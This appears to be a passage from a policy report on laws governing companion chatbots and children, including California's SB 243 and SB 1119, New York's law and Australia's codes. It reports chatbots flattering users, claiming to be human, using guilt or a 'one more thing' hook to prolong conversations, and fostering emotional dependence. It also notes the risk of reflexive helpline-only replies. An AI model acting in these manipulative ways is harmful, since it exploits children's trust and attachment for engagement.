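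The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Companies must also have a published protocol for preventing replies that contain suicidal or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must do more:

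- tell the user that the chatbot is AI
- repeat this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, with a suggestion to take a break
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct

Reminders probably help the teenagers in Harry's warning least, because they already know they are talking to software. According to a paper on "artificial intimacy" quoted in the committee's analysis, users are often well aware of this when they stop to think, but still find the experience emotionally meaningful. Labels also did not reduce the effect of flattery in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

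A notice may help a seven-year-old more, or a child whose chatbot claims to be human, as some characters did in the ParentsTogether test. It costs companies almost nothing. But a boy who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night will never see a break reminder that appears only after three hours.

The evidence for crisis protocols is stronger. OpenAI's own tests suggest that a company can reduce dangerous replies by working on them, but it is hard to check whether a protocol works. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report how many times they referred users to crisis services, and California will publish the figures. A high number could mean that a company detects distress well or that it shows a helpline to many users who aren't in distress. It also wouldn't show whether the referrals helped. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times before he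 died by suicide.

SB 1119 replaces SB 243's extra rules for known minors with stricter ones. The old rules would normally end on 1 January 2027, when new California laws usually take effect, but the stricter rules don't start until 1 July. Unless another law covers those six months, minors in California will have less protection during them than they have now.

### Limits on manipulation

SB 1119 is also known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to stop chatbots from behaving in certain ways towards children, such as claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks, encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support or praising the child excessively. New York's law bans outright any features that build emotional dependency in minors, with penalties of up to $25,000,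 according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

Some of these rules address effects that researchers have measured. SB 1119 turns off a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' findings on user profiles and flattery suggest that less memory would make chatbots a little more candid.

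The rules may still miss the most effective reply to a goodbye that De Freitas and colleagues tested, in which the chatbot says it has one more thing to tell the user. This keeps people talking longer than guilt does. Because it involves no pleading or threats, a company could argue that it is not "discouraging the child from taking breaks". SB 1119 should at least make it riskier for companies to keep replies that plead or use guilt.

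Lawmakers also have to choose which chatbots to cover. New York's definition covers any generative AI system that people can converse with and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). A customer service or research tool is exempt only if it can't talk about anything else. This broad definition makes sense because families have sued over deaths that followed the use of ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have lobbied for state bills to use narrower wording that would exempt some of their main products.

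A broad law could also make chatbots colder towards teenagers who have nobody else to talk to. SB 1119 doesn't forbid a chatbot to comfort a crying girl, and it expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. But a company that fears a lawsuit may not trust its model to comfort her without encouraging her to rely on it. The cheapest way to comply is to answer every sad message with a helpline number. Regulators could discourage this by testing whether replies are helpful as well as safe.

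Free-speech objections are harder to settle. Under a rule against "excessive praise," the government decides what a program may write to a teenager, and a company can't always know in advance which sentences will make someone dependent. Supporters can reply that the state is regulating a product sold to children, not an opinion. The judge in Megan Garcia's case declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but only at an early stage, and the suit later settled.

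### Age limits and age assurance

Age assurance means checking or estimating whether a user is a child. The weakest method is to ask for a date of birth. A company can also estimate age from a photograph of the user's face or from how the user writes, or ask for an identity document.

A separate California law requires apps to ask the operating system or app store for the user's age bracket. The chatbot company then learns that a girl is between 13 and 15, for example, without seeing her passport. This works well if her parents entered her real age when they set up the phone, but badly if she borrows her father's tablet.

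Software that estimates users' ages makes mistakes. Suppose that 200 of an app's 1,000 users are children, and that its software identifies 90% of them but mistakes 10% of the adults for children. It will catch 180 children and miss 20. It will also flag 80 adults, who then have to prove their age or lose access. If the company makes the software stricter to catch the remaining 20 children, it will flag more adults too.

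Privacy advocates worry about what happens to the proof of age. A database linking people's identities to their conversations with an AI girlfriend would be very useful to blackmailers. New York's law therefore requires companies to offer a method that doesn't use government identification and to delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California lets a company skip the age check if it gives every user the protections meant for children. This option is good for privacy but unattractive to companies whose adult customers pay for romantic conversations.

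In October 2025, after several lawsuits, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from chatting with its characters and introduce age checks. A ban prevents harm only if it keeps children out, and the industry had a poor record of doing so. In March 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reported on Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. Most relied on users to state their own age, according to CADE Project's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online*. Nomi and Chub AI told eSafety that they had no dedicated safety staff or moderators. eSafety had sent its questions in October 2025, so the findings may not reflect later changes.

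Australia bars children under 16 from having social media accounts but has not extended that ban to chatbots. Instead, its online safety codes require a companion chatbot that can produce sexually explicit, very violent or self-harm material to confirm that a user is an adult before giving access to that material. The check can happen at login or when the user asks for the material. The codes took effect on 9 March 2026, according to CADE Project's *Australia expands age verification rules to AI chatbots, app stores and online*, but some age checks were not due until 27 June, according to eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026). Companies that defy an order to comply risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*.

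As the regulator describes them, Australia's codes restrict chatbots' content but don't address children's attachment to chatbots. They would stop a chatbot from having sexual conversations with a 13-year-old, but not from telling her every night that it had missed her. Someone who shares Harry's main worry would therefore find Australia's rules less useful than New York's.

California came close to banning many companion chatbots for children in 2025. The bill, AB 1064, would have barred minors from using any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations with them. A strict reading of that phrase could have excluded nearly all chatbots built on language models, since any of them can occasionally produce a harmful reply. Child advocates thought AB 1064 protected children better than SB 243, according to CalMatters (2025). Governor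 Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 and promised a new bill that would let young people use AI safely.

In September 2026, Newsom signed a social media law that requires companies either to remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for under-16s or to keep those users out. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged him to veto it because it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences".

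A chatbot ban raises the same worry. It doesn't give the lonely teenagers in the Surgo Health survey anyone to confide in. They might turn to a counsellor or a friend instead, or to an app with weaker safeguards.

If Harry is right that children are attached to chatbots, a sudden ban will distress them, as adults' reactions to Replika's changes suggest. A company that enforces a new age limit should therefore end young users' access gradually, warn them beforehand, let them save their conversations and point them to people who can help. The risk of distress doesn't justify letting new children sign up.

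### Parental controls and alerts

Most large companies now offer parents some control. OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's, switch off memory and get an alert if its systems detect acute distress. Meta offers summaries of teenagers' chats and daily time limits, and Snap lets parents restrict its chatbot, My AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. These tools help parents who know about them and have time to set them up.

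SB 1119 is meant to protect the other children through default settings. For every child, companies must switch off notifications and memory and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. This avoids the flaw Arturo Béjar saw in Instagram's opt-in protections. But the daily limit applies separately to each company, so a child could spend two hours with one chatbot and then open another.

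Time limits also don't distinguish between harmful and helpful uses. Two hours could be far too long for a boy whose chatbot agrees that nobody likes him, and too short for a girl using one to learn calculus. South Korea's gaming curfew appeared to have no effect, although a limit enforced inside the chatbot may be harder to avoid than the curfew was.

Under California's new law, companies don't always have to alert parents when a child is in credible and imminent danger. According to the text in GovBuddy, they must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. Lecher describes a broader duty, writing that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The duty to tell a parent is firmer once the company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations.

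An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to notify linked parents within 12 hours if a child faced a substantial risk of harm. That would have reached more children in time, but also produced more false alarms. An alert can also put a child in danger. A teenager might be suicidal because his father beats him, or because he is gay and his parents would throw him out. SB 1119 exempts companies from alerting a parent when this would put the child at risk of serious harm, but software may not have enough information about the family to detect that risk. Letting the child choose another trusted adult in advance would help in some of these cases.

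Parental controls have support even among opponents of bans. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues for parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose warns against "moral panic" and counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety, which could leave companies with conflicting rules. That is a real burden, particularly for small companies. The obvious solution is a good federal law, which Congress has not passed.

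### Making companies pay

Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm. SB 243 lets injured people claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Under SB 1119, prosecutors will be able to seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children and parents will also be able to sue, but they will have to show serious distress to claim for emotional harm.

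There is some evidence that the threat of lawsuits changes products. Character.AI barred minors after families sued, and OpenAI announced its parental controls a week after the Raines sued. Both companies also faced bad publicity and political pressure, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause. Lawsuits also come after the harm is done, which is presumably why Harry regards payouts as incomplete.

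To catch problems sooner, SB 1119 requires an independent child safety audit by 2029 and every two years after that, but it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million until 2032. Most companion apps are probably small enough to qualify, even though some are among the products with the fewest staff to keep children safe. The June version of the bill would also have let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data. The final law dropped this provision, which was a loss because so little is known about how chatbots affect children.

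OpenAI backed the final law. *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed an earlier version unless legislators amended it, but called it "an important step in the right direction". A large company can afford compliance more easily than its smaller rivals can, though OpenAI's support doesn't mean the law is weak.

Liability deters a company much less once it has run out of money. Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026 and agreed to sell some assets to Disney for $20 million, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. On 2 December the company announced that another bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had won the auction for its app, brand and AI models. Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, calls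 the buyer a mystery company. The bid includes $24.7 million in cash and covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

The sale is not final. The bankruptcy court in Delaware plans to consider it on 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete it around the end of the month. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), users' accounts and chat histories will move to the new owner, except those of under-18s. Presumably this exception depends on the company knowing which users are under 18, so the private chats of a 15-year-old who passed for an adult could be transferred too.

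Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for handling user data. Rijo (2026) reported in November, in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, that the standard sale contract left out all nine. The court could still impose them. A companion chatbot's notes about a user are valuable for the same reason they are sensitive, and age limits do not protect adults who wrote to it as teenagers might have.

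### What parents can do

Before July 2027, parents can already enter a child's real age when they set up a phone, turn off a chatbot's memory and notifications where the app allows it, and link accounts so that they get alerts. It makes sense for parents to use the chatbot together with a young child. The Swedish six- and eight-year-olds were happy to ask ChatGPT why people behave as they do, and a parent who is listening can add information about the child's friends that ChatGPT doesn't have.

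Talking with a teenager is likely to achieve more than checking up on them, and the parent will probably have to start the conversation. A parent might ask what the chatbot is good at and what it gets wrong. Teenagers who expect to lose their phones if they answer honestly have good reason to lie.

Parents can watch for the signs suggested by the definition of emotional dependence, such as a child who can't cut back, gives up friends or hobbies, or becomes very upset when the chatbot is unavailable. Hours of use are a poor guide by comparison. Parents can also try the app themselves for longer than a few messages, because dangerous advice may come only later.

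If a child seems dependent on a chatbot, gradually reducing use and arranging more time with other people is probably better than deleting the app overnight. A child who talks about suicide needs help from a person immediately, which in the United States can mean calling or texting the 988 crisis line, and parents shouldn't rely on the chatbot to notice. No trial has tested any of this advice with children who use chatbots, but most of it is easy to try and unlikely to do harm.

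### Whether a slowdown would help

Tanno reports that Harry also joined calls for an urgent slowdown in AI development and warned that the technology was moving too fast for researchers to keep up. The proposed slowdown mainly targets frontier models, the most capable systems companies are building.

Slowing AI development would do little about the companion chatbots that children can already use, because these don't need a frontier model. Character.AI's existing models are part of its bankruptcy sale, and the new owner plans to keep the app running. People don't necessarily love more capable models more, either. GPT-4o's most devoted users fought to keep it because they found its successor cold. Progress can also make chatbots safer. OpenAI's later model gave acceptable replies to suicidal users more often than its predecessor, so a pause at the wrong moment could have left children with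 the worse model.

The best argument for a slowdown is that research and laws lag behind new chatbots. A study that follows children for three years will report on chatbots that companies have long since replaced, and California's first compulsory audits aren't due until 2029. New models could make a companion's voice, memory and sense of timing far more convincing, and children could grow attached before anyone had tested the effects. A pause would let researchers and regulators catch up, but it would help only if they used the time to study children. Companies could also still add voices, reminders and affectionate characters to existing models.

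A slowdown would also need wide agreement, or users could turn to models from countries that had not slowed down. At the same meeting, Hillary Clinton said that the American and Chinese presidents should discuss international agreements on AI risks, according to the AP report. Such an agreement would be an indirect way to protect children from chatbots, though people who fear superintelligence may think it worth the effort.

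A narrower delay would suit Harry's purpose better. SB 1119 requires companies to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and to reduce the risks they find. Lawmakers could go further and keep new companion features away from minors until independent researchers have tested them. Adults could still use the features, and AI research could continue. Companies would object that teenagers would miss improvements, so the rule would need a quick route for changes that make chatbots safer.
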